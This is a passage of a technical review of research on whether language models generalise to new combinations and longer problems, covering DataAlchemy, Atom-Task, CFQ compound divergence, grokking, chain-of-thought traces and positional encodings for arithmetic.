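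### Atom-Task and GSM8K

Liang and colleagues tested the idea on Atom-Task, in which a model applies a list of operations to a string of six Greek letters. The five operations reverse the string, swap letters in fixed pairs, double each letter, remove consecutive repeats, or move the first letter to the end. They fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-4B on short lists and tested it on longer ones, with 500 problems for each length. They kept the total number of training steps at about 5,000.

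| Training data | Steps written out? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-step lists | yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3-step lists | yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3- and 5-step lists | yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| 1-step lists | no | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-step lists | no | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 3- and 5-step lists | no | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

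Writing out the steps helped in another experiment, where one operation appeared only in single-step examples. When that operation was moving the first letter (the last in the list above), the model solved 80.1% of nine-step problems if it wrote out the steps and 9.7% if it did not.

The top row is closest to the theorem, because the model was trained only on single steps, and it is also the weakest of the three with written steps. If the model were equally reliable at every step regardless of list length, 91.8% on three steps would imply about 77% on nine. The actual score is 22.3%, so the steps of a long problem must be harder for the model than the steps it was trained on. One likely reason is that the full inputs are unfamiliar, even though the operations are not. At each step the model writes the current string and the remaining operations. A model trained on one-step lists has only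 seen lists with a single operation, but a nine-step problem starts with a list of nine. Doubling operations can also make the strings longer than usual.

In another experiment, the model no longer wrote out the remaining operations and the current input at each step. Average accuracy fell from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems, but only from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems. This result fits the requirement that the text contain the full state.

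The experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are weaker evidence. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 30,000 worked examples from another mathematics dataset, MetaMathQA. With written steps, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 2.5% to 39.1% for Llama2-7B and from 64.4% to 79.2% for Qwen2.5-3B. Without written steps, the models reached 8.2% and 19.4%. Liang and colleagues then selected training examples that differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of answer, and accuracy stayed between 36.6% and 38.7% for Llama and between 78.6% and 79.5% for Qwen. They acknowledge that the two datasets belong to the same family. Qwen also solved nearly two thirds of the problems before any training on MetaMathQA, so it is unclear which steps were new to it.

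### When the instruction itself is new

The two theorems are compatible. Both are upper bounds, and neither implies that a model will fail. Zhao and colleagues compare whole problems, so any unseen combination is as far from the training data as possible. Liang and colleagues compare individual steps, which may all be familiar even when the whole problem is new.

The experimental results still look hard to reconcile, since one group's models almost never solved a new combination and the other's usually did. The format of the input may explain part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues write the shift as [F1] and the rotation as [F2], and put both codes after the word. Suppose a model trained on [F1][F2], [F2][F1] and [F2][F2] has to carry out [F1][F1]. That pair of codes never appeared in training, so the input to the first step is new. The model then writes the shifted word followed by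 [F1], the one operation left. A word followed by [F1] did appear in training, in the second half of [F2][F1], but the original [F1][F1] is still in the text, so the full input to the second step is also new. The condition of the step-wise theorem therefore fails at both steps. Only the bound with the extra terms still applies, and it may be too loose to guarantee anything.

Strictly speaking, the condition fails in Atom-Task too, because a list of nine operations is also new. Qwen3-4B still handled such lists, at least after training on lists of three or more. It had the advantage of earlier training on a great deal of other text, including many instructions to do one thing after another, and its fine-tuning data was more varied. Five operations make 125 possible three-step lists, and the roughly 1,660 training examples probably covered almost all of them. That variety favors learning to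 work through a list from left to right. Training on three instructions favors this far less, because a model can treat each pair of codes as a single command with its own procedure.

Neither theorem explains how a model learns to read a new instruction as a sequence of old ones. An experimenter could avoid the question by having ordinary software keep the list of operations and show the model one at a time. Each input would then have a familiar form, and the theorem would apply much more directly. But the software would be doing the part of the task that the test of new combinations was meant to examine.

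### Compound divergence

Earlier researchers on semantic parsing, the translation of sentences into formal queries, had found a way to measure how much training and test data differ in their parts and in how those parts are combined. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) built CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a dataset of 239,357 questions, mostly about films, people and companies, each with a query that retrieves the answer from a database. A program generates each question by applying rules and records which ones it used. The individual rules are the atoms, and their combinations are the compounds. A good test keeps the atoms about equally frequent in the training and test data but makes the compounds as different as possible.

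Here is a small example based on theirs, counting only two question forms and two verbs.

| Question | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Who directed …? | 50% | 0% |
| Did … produce …? | 50% | 0% |
| Who produced …? | 0% | 50% |
| Did … direct …? | 0% | 50% |

"Who", "did", "direct" and "produce" each appear in half of the training questions and half of the test questions, so the atom frequencies are identical. No compound appears in both sets.

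Keysers and colleagues measure both with the Chernoff coefficient. If an element has frequency p in training and q in the test, then

divergence = 1 − Σ p^α · q^(1−α)

with α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds. In the example, the atom divergence is 0 and the compound divergence is 1. The low α for compounds makes it matter much more whether a combination occurs in training at all than how often. Suppose the two test questions made up 10% of training, and the two training questions made up 10% of the test. The compound divergence would drop from 1 to 0.15, while the total variation distance between the same combinations would still be 0.8. A few examples of a combination may be enough to learn it, so the lower number seems more sensible.

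A test made up of query patterns that never occur in training, as others had proposed, can still be close to the training data. On CFQ, such a split has a compound divergence of only 0.008, compared with 0 for a random split and about 0.7 for the splits that Keysers and colleagues built to maximise the divergence. SCAN's length split has 0.44, which fits the discovery that it removed a whole pattern from training. The accuracy of three kinds of neural network fell as the divergence rose, and the correlation was stronger than Keysers and colleagues had expected. *-CFQ* (2020) also reports that accuracy falls as divergence rises for networks designed to generalise to new combinations.

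The same calculation shows a flaw in the letter-string test. If training covers three instructions equally and the test is "rotate, then rotate", rotation makes up a third of the operations in training and all of them in the test. The atom divergence is 0.42, but Keysers and colleagues allow at most 0.02. Some of the difficulty could therefore come from rotation being more common in the test than in training. Training on the two mixed instructions and testing on the two repeated ones would balance the operations, but the model would then never have seen an operation repeated in training.

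Compound divergence has weaknesses. The splits with the highest divergence also change the length of the queries somewhat, so they don't perfectly isolate the effect of new combinations. *Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) points out that CFQ's validation sets, which developers use to tune their models, come from the same distribution as the test sets and so leak information about the test. The biggest limitation is that someone has to know the rules that generate the examples. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extends the method to questions that no program generated, but it has to define the compounds from the target queries alone and only requires each atom to appear at least once in training.

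### What can be done for deployed models

All of these measures need the training data, which outsiders don't have for most deployed models. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model has seen three problems of a given type or 10,000, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. The number matters because, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out, a model that has seen many problems of one type can solve new ones by habit instead of reasoning.

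**Searching open training data** is the most direct method, but it only works for the few models whose developers publish their data, and finding no match is weak evidence that none exists. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for 76% of the CodeForces problems when they checked the top 100 matches in each training dataset, but the closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4%. The language model that judged the matches also missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training item was a more general problem that included the test problem.

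The search uses embeddings to find candidates, but similar embeddings don't guarantee a useful resemblance. Fine-tuning on the non-duplicate items closest to a benchmark did not raise scores on that benchmark. This is also a reason to be cautious about the format score above.

Perplexity summarises how much probability a language model assigns to the tokens in a text, and is higher when the text is less likely. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity to estimate distance from the training data, and confirms on an open model that it correlates strongly with how often short word sequences occur in the training text. Perplexity therefore measures how familiar the wording is, which can differ from how familiar the task is. A random string of letters has high perplexity even if the cipher applied to it is common in puzzle books, and a new puzzle in plain English may have low perplexity.

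Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, measure how unfamiliar an input is to a model by examining the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders. These small networks are trained to rebuild that activity from a limited number of features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. The idea is that an unfamiliar input will activate more features, or that the autoencoder will rebuild the activity less accurately. They trained a small model from scratch on simple stories without spelling mistakes, then added typos to its input. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features were active. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos in 5% of the words of a question lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 66.7% to 51.0%. The number of active features also rose.

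The small model had certainly never seen a typo, but Llama must have seen millions, so for Llama the signal can't simply mean that something was absent from training. It may instead show that the input disrupts the model's processing, which is still useful to know. Also, Llama's autoencoder was trained on chat conversations, so an input may look strange because it is unlike those conversations. Suresh and colleagues combine the two signals into one score, which was almost uncorrelated (below 0.09) with two established measures of novelty on the same texts with typos. The score and those measures therefore can't both be ranking texts by their distance from the training data. The shifts they tested were mostly on the surface, such as typos, writing style and errors in speech transcripts, so it is unknown whether "rotate, then rotate" would raise the score. The method also needs access to the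 model's weights, which developers of closed models don't provide.

People can judge whether a puzzle requires a new idea, which word counts can't measure, but they disagree. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), five people ranked 30 solutions to practical problems by novelty, and the reported correlations between pairs of them ranged from 0.33 to 0.57. Averaging many ratings reduces the noise, but the ratings still measure what is new to people, which may differ from what is new relative to a model's training data.

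*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) shows that ideas people rate as more novel can be more familiar to a model than ideas they rate as less novel. It uses research ideas submitted to a machine learning conference for 2022 and 2023, which reviewers had graded for novelty at the time. Current models recognised 72% of the ideas with the highest novelty grade and 33% of those with the lowest. The papers may well have entered the models' training data since then.

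Automated checks for novelty can also miss overlap with training data. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) use one language model to invent tasks and another to reject those too similar to earlier ones. The filter compares each new task with the three most similar tasks in their archive, not with the training data of the models that will attempt it. They also describe standard benchmarks such as MMLU as out of distribution, but only relative to the invented tasks. The models they started from may already have been trained on those benchmarks.

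## Small models trained from scratch on new combinations

Zhao and colleagues first described DataAlchemy, the environment for their letter-string experiments, in August 2025 and published a revised account in July 2026 in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference. They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that reproduces patterns from training and breaks down outside them. But other researchers have trained small models on similar tasks and found that they handle new combinations well, so the conclusion may depend heavily on how DataAlchemy is set up.

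### Four combinations of two operations

DataAlchemy uses the 13-place letter shift and the one-place rotation from the worked example at the start. Its standard strings have four letters, so there are 456,976 possible strings. For "ACIA [F1][F2]", which means shift and then rotate, the model should write "NPVN [F2]" and then "PVNN". The standard model is a tiny four-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 68,000 parameters.

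Zhao and colleagues trained models on some of the four possible combinations and tested them on two shifts in a row:

| Trained on | Their label for the test | Whole chain correct |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, shift | in distribution | 100% |
| The other three combinations | new composition | 0.01% |
| Shift, rotate | partly out of distribution | 0% |
| Rotate, rotate | out of distribution | 0% |

The last row is weak evidence about reasoning. The code [F1] never appeared in training, so no person or model could know that it means a 13-place shift. The third row's label, "partly out of distribution", is misleading. Zhao and colleagues define it as including at least one operation absent from training, but the models in that row had practised the shift. They had seen it in only one combination, while the models in the second row had seen it in two. The two middle rows therefore both test new combinations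 of familiar operations, and the models' failures on them need explaining.

### Why the second step goes wrong

The models trained on three combinations always got the first step of the fourth right. For example, given AAAD and two shifts, one model correctly output NNNQ and a statement that one shift remained. It then rotated the string and answered NNQN instead of AAAD.

A model that always makes this mistake will still occasionally be right. For example, shifting ANAN gives NANA, and rotating NANA gives ANAN, which is also the result of two shifts. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 strings, or 0.006%, which rounds to the 0.01% in the table. Zhao and colleagues give the share as 0.1% in their text, but they also attribute it to such coincidences. So the models were applying a definite but wrong procedure rather than guessing.

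The training data allowed this procedure. Whenever a shift came first in training, a rotation followed, because the experimenters had held back the only alternative. A model could learn to do whatever the second code says, or it could learn to rotate after every shift and use the second code only after a rotation. Both rules fit every training example. A person would choose the first rule because it is simpler. These models did not, which is an informative result. But with two operations, holding back any one combination always leaves some first operation with only one possible successor. With ten operations, nine could still follow, and a model that ignored the second code would make constant mistakes in training.

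Two 13-place shifts restore the original string, so the correct answer in every row of the table is the string in the question. A model trained on this combination could get its answers by copying, which makes the 100% less impressive, although it also had to write the shifted string in between. Copying doesn't explain the failures, because the models scored the same 0.01% when the held-out combination was two rotations.

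The other is that the operations commute, so their order doesn't affect the answer. The three training combinations therefore amount to only two different functions. The shortcut in the APPLE example works for the same reason. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got 0% of the steps right but 100% of the answers. Zhao and colleagues call such reasoning unfaithful. It does disregard the instruction, but the written step is a valid route to the answer, and nothing here indicates that the model took a different one.

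The later version removes this coincidence by adding a third operation that gives a different result depending on whether it comes before or after rotation. Models trained on one order and tested on the other got every step and every answer wrong, which confirms that the earlier correct answers were an accident of the design. When models were trained on three combinations and tested on the fourth, they got between 6.7% and 9.2% of whole chains right. However, each of these tests still uses only two of the three operations, so the training data are as ambiguous as before.

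### New lengths, letters and formats

Models trained on four-letter strings solved none of the problems with two, three, five or six letters. Given the five letters IGLLQ, one model wrote a four-letter answer. Padding the training examples to a fixed length made no difference. Joining examples together and cutting them into blocks helped, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the models seeing a range of effective lengths.

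Models trained on two-step problems also failed on one-step and three-step problems. When asked to shift AABD once, a model wrote eight letters of intermediate text and then answered AABD. It had trained only on double shifts, where the correct answer is always the original string, so it may have copied the input. When the experimenters replaced part of the training data with problems of a different length, scores on those problems rose. Once few problems of the original length were left in the data, the models could no longer solve problems of that length.

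These failures have much the same cause as the failures on new combinations. If every training example has four letters and two steps, nothing in the data shows that either number can change. The rule "stop after four letters" fits the examples as well as "stop when you run out of letters".

The tests with new letters are harder. Some models trained on strings made from the letters A to M and then had to handle N to Z. When one had to rotate NNNQ, it wrote AACE. A person can move a symbol they have never seen from the start of a string to the end, but a network of this kind has to learn what each letter is from examples. The models also scored 0% when the letters were familiar and only their arrangement was new.

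For the format tests, Zhao and colleagues inserted meaningless tokens into the question, deleted tokens, replaced them, or did a mixture of these. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, and insertions usually did the most damage. Noise in the letters or operation codes lowered accuracy far more than noise elsewhere. This is expected, at least for deletions and replacements, because they can change the problem itself. In one example, they deleted one of two codes and counted the one-step answer as correct, so the model faced a new number of steps as well as a new format. Insertions are a fairer test because a careful reader could ignore the extra token.

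### Repairing the failure with a few examples

Fine-tuning on a small share of data from the new combination, about 0.00015, restored the models' performance. That would be 69 of the 456,976 strings. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the training distribution without giving the model any abstract reasoning ability.

The number is also evidence against the more sweeping reading of their result, that the model had no procedure. Sixty-nine examples don't contain the answers to hundreds of thousands of other strings, so the model must have learned a procedure from them. It learned faster when the new combination was closer to what it had practised, which suggests that it was reusing operations it had already learned. But it had not learned that a new pair of codes means one familiar operation followed by another. Like Lake and Baroni's networks with "jump", it needed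 examples where a person would need none, but that is a much smaller defect than having no procedure.

### Goedecke's objections and the larger models

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, argues that the first version of the experiment used too small a model. He gives its size as about 600,000 parameters, although the later version lists a model of the same depth and width at 68,000. He thinks reasoning emerges only in much larger models and doubts that the results would carry over to one with 1, 10 or 100 billion parameters.

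The later version partly answers him. Zhao and colleagues trained twelve models from scratch, the largest with 3 billion parameters, using two standard designs. The larger models learned familiar problems faster but failed on new ones in the same way. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the first model lacked capacity. But all twelve models, regardless of size, were trained only on letter strings.

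Goedecke also argues that the task is computation, not reasoning. Reasoning, as he understands it, involves choosing between approaches and changing course when one fails, as reasoning models do when they write "wait" and try something else. In DataAlchemy the codes dictate every step, so the model has nothing to choose. He is right that the experiment doesn't test whether models recover from a wrong approach. But I don't think this makes the failure irrelevant. Most reasoning includes some steps that carry out a known procedure, and a system that really could not follow familiar instructions in a new order would struggle with those steps too.

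The strongest reply to him would be results from models that people use. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the letter strings. Both scored 100% on familiar combinations. On new ones, LLaMA scored 8.52% and Qwen 0.01%, and both scored 0% on the two harder shifts. They also failed almost completely when the number of steps changed. Zhao and colleagues take this as strong evidence that their findings hold for real-world models.

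The training makes this doubtful. With 24,000 updates on 128 examples each, the models were trained on about 3 million examples, all in the same rigid format. The codes [F1] and [F2] mean nothing in ordinary text, so they probably did little to trigger what the models had already learned about ciphers or following instructions. Neither model then solved any one-step problems, though both had learned to do two steps perfectly. It is more likely that the fine-tuning had fixed the form of their output than that models with 8 and 14 billion parameters could not do half the task.

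*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which larger fine-tuned models did no better than smaller ones on new combinations, or did worse. When the models learned from examples in the prompt instead, larger ones did better, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them. Fine-tuning can therefore hide what a model gains from its size. But it doesn't always prevent generalisation. Qwen3-4B handled long lists in Atom-Task after fine-tuning on a more varied set of string operations.

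The experiment with LLaMA and Qwen shows that pretraining doesn't protect a model from narrow fine-tuning. To test a deployed model's reasoning, one could leave its weights unchanged, explain the two operations in plain English, and let it reason in writing before answering, without limiting how much it writes.

A smaller problem with the format tests on these two models is that the stated noise level of 5% understates how much the noise changed. At that level, LLaMA scored 32.3% and Qwen 10.0%. If each token had a 5% chance of being disturbed, about 70% of the questions should have been unchanged, since a question has about seven tokens. Both models answer undisturbed questions perfectly, so they should have scored at least that high. The noise must have affected a longer prompt or worked differently from the description.

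### More operations, and better results

Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, had already trained transformers from scratch on the same two kinds of operation, replacing symbols and reordering them, but with many more operations to combine. Each instruction has five slots, and each slot either applies one of its own four functions or does nothing, which allows 3,125 instructions. Allowing any function in any slot raises the total to about 4 million.

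They used only 100,000 training samples, fewer than the number of strings Zhao and colleagues had for a single combination. Models trained on a small part of the 3,125 instructions could carry out others that were not in their training data, and they did better when they wrote out the intermediate strings.

If a function had always appeared in its own slot during training, the models also failed at some instructions that put it elsewhere. Ramesh and colleagues measure how far an instruction departs from the usual order by counting the functions that are out of place. This distance doesn't depend on the model's score, and a measure like that was hard to find for DataAlchemy. A little variety in the order of the functions during training was enough to make the models more flexible. DataAlchemy's training data have an extreme form of the same ordering bias, because a shift never follows a shift.

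*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) reports a similar result with a simulated robot that learned to follow commands made up of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The robot practised a third of the possible commands and was then tested on the rest. It succeeded on 85.1% of the new commands when there were 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, but on 29% when there were 4 verbs, 4 adjectives and 3 nouns. The smaller vocabulary also reduced the number of practised commands from 60 to 16, so the experiment can't separate the effect of variety from that of having more examples.

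### Combining facts without writing anything down

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, show more of what happens inside a network that learns to combine facts. They trained transformers on random facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and had them complete sentences like "Barack's wife was born in…" without first writing the wife's name.

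The main experiment used 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. The network was trained on all of the individual facts and about 270,000 combinations of them. After 14,000 training steps it had learned its training examples almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new combinations was at most 9.2%. When training continued for about 50 times as long, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking.

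The speed of the improvement depended on the ratio of combinations to single facts, and hardly at all on the total amount of data. At a ratio of 18 to 1, the network reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished learning the training examples. Wang, Yue and colleagues explain this by how much the network has to store. A network that memorises needs to store every fact and every combination separately, while one that has learned to combine facts needs to store each fact at most twice. The more combinations there are, the more storage the network saves by learning the rule, and training tends to favour the solution that needs less storage.

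If the same is true of letter strings, it would explain much of DataAlchemy's result. A network can handle three pairs of codes with three fixed procedures, which take up little more capacity than a general rule, so learning the rule has almost no advantage. Nobody has shown this for DataAlchemy, but it fits the success of Ramesh and colleagues' models, which had to handle thousands of instructions.

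The networks still failed to combine facts that they had seen only individually in training. These made up 5% of the facts, and accuracy on combinations of them stayed at zero even after 2 million training steps. The researchers traced the network's internal activity and found that its lower layers look up the first fact and its upper layers look up the second. The upper layers need their own copy of a fact to do this, and training puts a copy there only if the fact has served as the second step in some combination. When the task was to compare two entities instead, the networks generalised to facts that had never appeared in a comparison.

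The label "in distribution" can be confusing. Wang, Yue and colleagues use it for the test on which their networks reached nearly 100%, but that test consists of new combinations of facts that had each appeared in other combinations in training. In this report's terms, that result is a success at compositional generalisation. Their out-of-distribution test is closer to SCAN's "jump" split, in which a word appears in training only in isolation.

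Their explanation may also account for why writing out the steps helps. Once a model has written "Michelle", it can look up her year of birth as a single fact, starting again from the lowest layer, so it doesn't need a second copy of that fact.

### How finely to write out the steps

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, measured how much the written steps contribute by training some models on questions and answers alone and others on full worked solutions. One task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a row of numbers. For 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the answer is 3, from a subsequence such as 3, 4, 5. Another is to count the routes to the end of a path in jumps of one, two or three squares when some squares are forbidden. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on these two tasks. For a third task, working out equations from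 examples, they fine-tuned a pretrained model, Phi-3.5-mini, and tested it on two different shifts from the training data.

| Task | Familiar, answers only | Familiar, with steps | Shifted, answers only | Shifted, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting routes | 83% | 100% | 21% | 81% |
| Increasing subsequence | 97% | 99.5% | 14% | 75% |
| Equations, first shift | 39% | 100% | 2% | 95.9% |
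| Equations, second shift | 49% | 95% | 12.6% | 90.5% |

The subsequence task gives the clearest comparison because both kinds of model had mastered the familiar problems. Only the models that wrote out the steps did well on the shifted problems. The answer-only models had not learned the original equation task properly, so their low scores on the shifted equations are less surprising.

More data did not make up for missing steps. On the route and subsequence tasks, models trained only on answers reached about 30% on shifted problems, even with 10 million training examples. Models that saw only a random 30 to 50% of the steps in each solution also did worse on shifted problems, presumably because each remaining step then relied on work that wasn't shown.

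These shifts are fairly mild. The subsequence models trained on rows of 4 and 16 numbers and were tested on rows of 10, and the route models trained on 20 and 40 squares and were tested on 30. Each test length lies between the two training lengths, so the models didn't have to extrapolate. Training on two lengths also showed them that length can vary, which DataAlchemy's models had no way to learn.

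Written steps can't fully explain the disagreement, because DataAlchemy's models wrote them too. A model seems to need varied training to treat an instruction as a series of parts, and written steps then help it carry them out. Size matters less in these experiments. Wang, Yue and colleagues found, as Zhao and colleagues did, that larger networks learn faster but don't generalise differently. More data of the same kind helps somewhat. *-CFQ* reports that errors on new combinations keep falling as the training set grows, but don't disappear at any size tested.

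### When the steps belong to another problem

Experiments by Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University complicate the idea that written steps help because the model reasons with them. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), the model receives the start, goal and walls of a maze on a 30-by-30 grid and has to write a path.

The intermediate text comes from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of squares to examine and a closed list of squares already examined. For each square, it records the length of the path to it and an estimate of the distance still to go. A line of the text might add the square (3,4) to the open list with these two numbers. Because the format is fixed, a program can check whether each line follows from the algorithm. Such a check would be very difficult for the free-form text of a deployed reasoning model.

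The group then trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the search record of a different maze. If models learned by following the search, this should have ruined their performance. *Position* (2025), the group's case against treating intermediate text as thought, reports that accuracy stayed the same or rose. Further training raised the accuracy of these models again, but very few of their traces were valid. That training rewards only the final path, so it does not directly encourage correct search records.

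The group suggests that a consistent pattern in the text may matter more than its meaning. They also give models a trivial maze without walls to show that the length of the intermediate text is a poor guide to a problem's difficulty.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found a milder version of this effect in pretrained models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on solutions written by a stronger model, including some that ended in a wrong answer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, these flawed solutions could be better training material than correct human-written ones. The researchers think this is because the flawed solutions were closer to how the models already wrote and because many of their steps were correct.

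Their other results show that correctness still matters. In Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number using a few given numbers, the models scored near zero at first. They reached 16 to 21% after training on solutions with wrong answers and 34 to 38% after training on solutions with right answers. A solution with a wrong answer may also contain only one bad step, whereas the search record of another maze is unrelated to the problem.

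Whether a model relies on its intermediate text seems to depend on how it was trained. The models trained on swapped traces learned from data in which the trace was useless for finding the path, so training favored finding it some other way. Their results therefore don't show that models never use written steps. The subsequence models learned from steps that led to the answer, and they did much worse without them. The text alone isn't enough to tell whether the model that wrote it relied on it.

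This means that neither a flawless derivation nor an invalid one proves whether the model used the written steps or guessed. In one DataAlchemy failure, a model that had to shift HUSP twice wrote the shifted string UHFC, followed by the code for a rotation, and then rotated, so its answer followed from what it had written. In another, the model that had to shift AAAD twice wrote the code for a shift but rotated anyway. To find out whether a written step affects the answer, an experimenter would have to change the step and let the model continue from there.

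## Problems longer than those in training

DataAlchemy's models trained on strings of a single length. A fairer test trains a model on every length up to some limit, then tests it on longer ones. This is the cleanest shift available, because the number of symbols or steps grows while the rule, the symbols and the instruction stay the same. Someone who can add two 10-digit numbers on paper can also add two 20-digit numbers, given more time and paper.

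### Addition as the test case

To add 42 and 39, we add 2 and 9, write 1, carry 1, and then add 4, 3 and the carry. Each column involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes only 200 possible cases, and short training sums can include them all. The harder part is finding the two digits that belong in the same column, because their positions change as the numbers grow. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that when transformers trained on sums of up to 10 digits got 11-digit sums wrong, they had often added digits next to the right ones.

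The usual way of writing numbers makes addition harder still. A language model writes from left to right, so it has to produce the leading digit first, and that digit may depend on a carry that starts in the units column. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the carry runs through all three columns. Many experimenters therefore reverse the digits so that the model can start with the units. Longer numbers also allow longer carry chains, so testing on them changes slightly more than length.

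*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) found no length generalisation in addition when numbers were written the ordinary way. The transformers did no better than chance on sums five or more symbols longer than those in training.

### Positions the model has never seen

A transformer processes all the symbols in its input at once, so it needs a separate signal for their order. In the simplest scheme, it learns a list of numbers for each position. If no training example goes past position 80, the list for position 81 never gets trained.

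Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, exposed models to high position numbers during training by drawing positions at random from a much larger range than the training strings needed and keeping them in order. A five-letter string might get the positions 3, 17, 42, 58 and 90. Across 6,000 models and 15 tasks, this method raised test accuracy by 12.0% on average.

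Unseen positions can't be the only cause of errors on longer inputs, though. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) randomly shifted positions during training, so the models had seen every position used in the test. Results on longer inputs improved but were still imperfect, and removing the position signal had a similar effect.

A position encoding designed for arithmetic does much better. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) introduces Abacus Embeddings, which give the same position code to all digits with the same place value. Models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could then add numbers of 100 or more digits. But the hard part of the task was working out which digits belong together, and the code supplies that information.

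Zhou, Alon and colleagues used a more general position scheme, FIRE, which depends on the distance between two symbols relative to their place in the text. They combined it with random positions, reversed digits and labels for the digits. After training on sums of up to 40 digits, their best run out of ten scored above 98% on 100-digit sums, while the best runs with three other schemes became visibly worse beyond 60 digits. Random positions helped FIRE considerably but badly hurt another scheme, KerpleLog, so the effect of a remedy depends on the scheme it is combined with.

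### Attention spread over more symbols

To decide which symbols matter, a transformer gives each one a score and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of symbol i = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N))

If the relevant symbol scores 5 points higher than all the others, which have equal scores, it gets 60% of the weight in a text of 100 symbols but only 13% in a text of 1,000. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the rule that a symbol needs a lead of about ln(N) to keep half of the weight in a text of N symbols. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that this spreading of weight comes from softmax itself. The spreading affects even simple tasks, such as finding the smallest number in a list.

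One remedy is to multiply all scores by ln(N). A lead of 1 then becomes a lead of ln(N), so the relevant symbol keeps about half the weight at any length. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with a function that avoids the fading. Models trained with it from the start handled longer inputs better, and switching already trained models to it also helped somewhat.

Another remedy gives low-scoring symbols a weight of exactly zero, so adding more of them has no effect. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that attention can then stay equally concentrated at any length if the relevant symbols score higher than the rest by a wide enough margin. But this helps only if the model has learned which symbols are relevant.

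### A procedure tied to one length

A model can also learn a way of finding digits that works only for the lengths it was trained on. Index hints label the digits to make them easier to find, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. After writing "b", the model can find the earlier b's and add the digits that follow them. Without these hints, models failed on longer sums with all four position schemes that Zhou, Alon and colleagues tried, and with two of the schemes they did poorly even on 40-digit sums, a length they had trained on.

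Zhou, Bradley and colleagues tested hints on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chains. With the digits reversed, most runs reached perfect accuracy once the training sums were longer than 40 digits. With the digits in ordinary order, no model generalised until the researchers changed the training data to include many more long carries.

Other procedures need more steps than the network has layers. The natural way to check whether a row of bits has an even number of ones is to go along the row and keep a running answer. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't take one step per bit before it writes its answer. A scratchpad, which is a chain of thought in a fixed format, lets it write the running answer after each 1 and continue from there. Models without a scratchpad did no better than chance on rows five bits longer than those in training. When models had both a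 scratchpad and index hints, most runs were perfect on 50-bit rows once they had trained on rows of more than 35 bits.

Scratchpads don't always help. Without one, models could find the most common symbol in sequences much longer than those in training, and adding a scratchpad that seemed natural to people lowered the models' accuracy.

Looped transformers run the same block of layers several times, with more passes for longer problems. In *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), they outperformed the baselines on longer inputs in tasks such as copying, parity (the even-or-odd task) and addition. Their successes and failures are harder to interpret because both the input length and the number of passes can exceed those in training. In one design that *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) examines, an input of n symbols gets n passes, and training covers at most 12 symbols. An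 input of 20 symbols therefore gets 20 passes, while training never used more than 12.

The training lengths matter a great deal too. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained models with FIRE on four different ranges:

| Longest sums in training | Number of training examples | Generalised up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 120 million | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 60 million | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 40 million | 45 digits |
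| 40 digits | 30 million | 100 digits |

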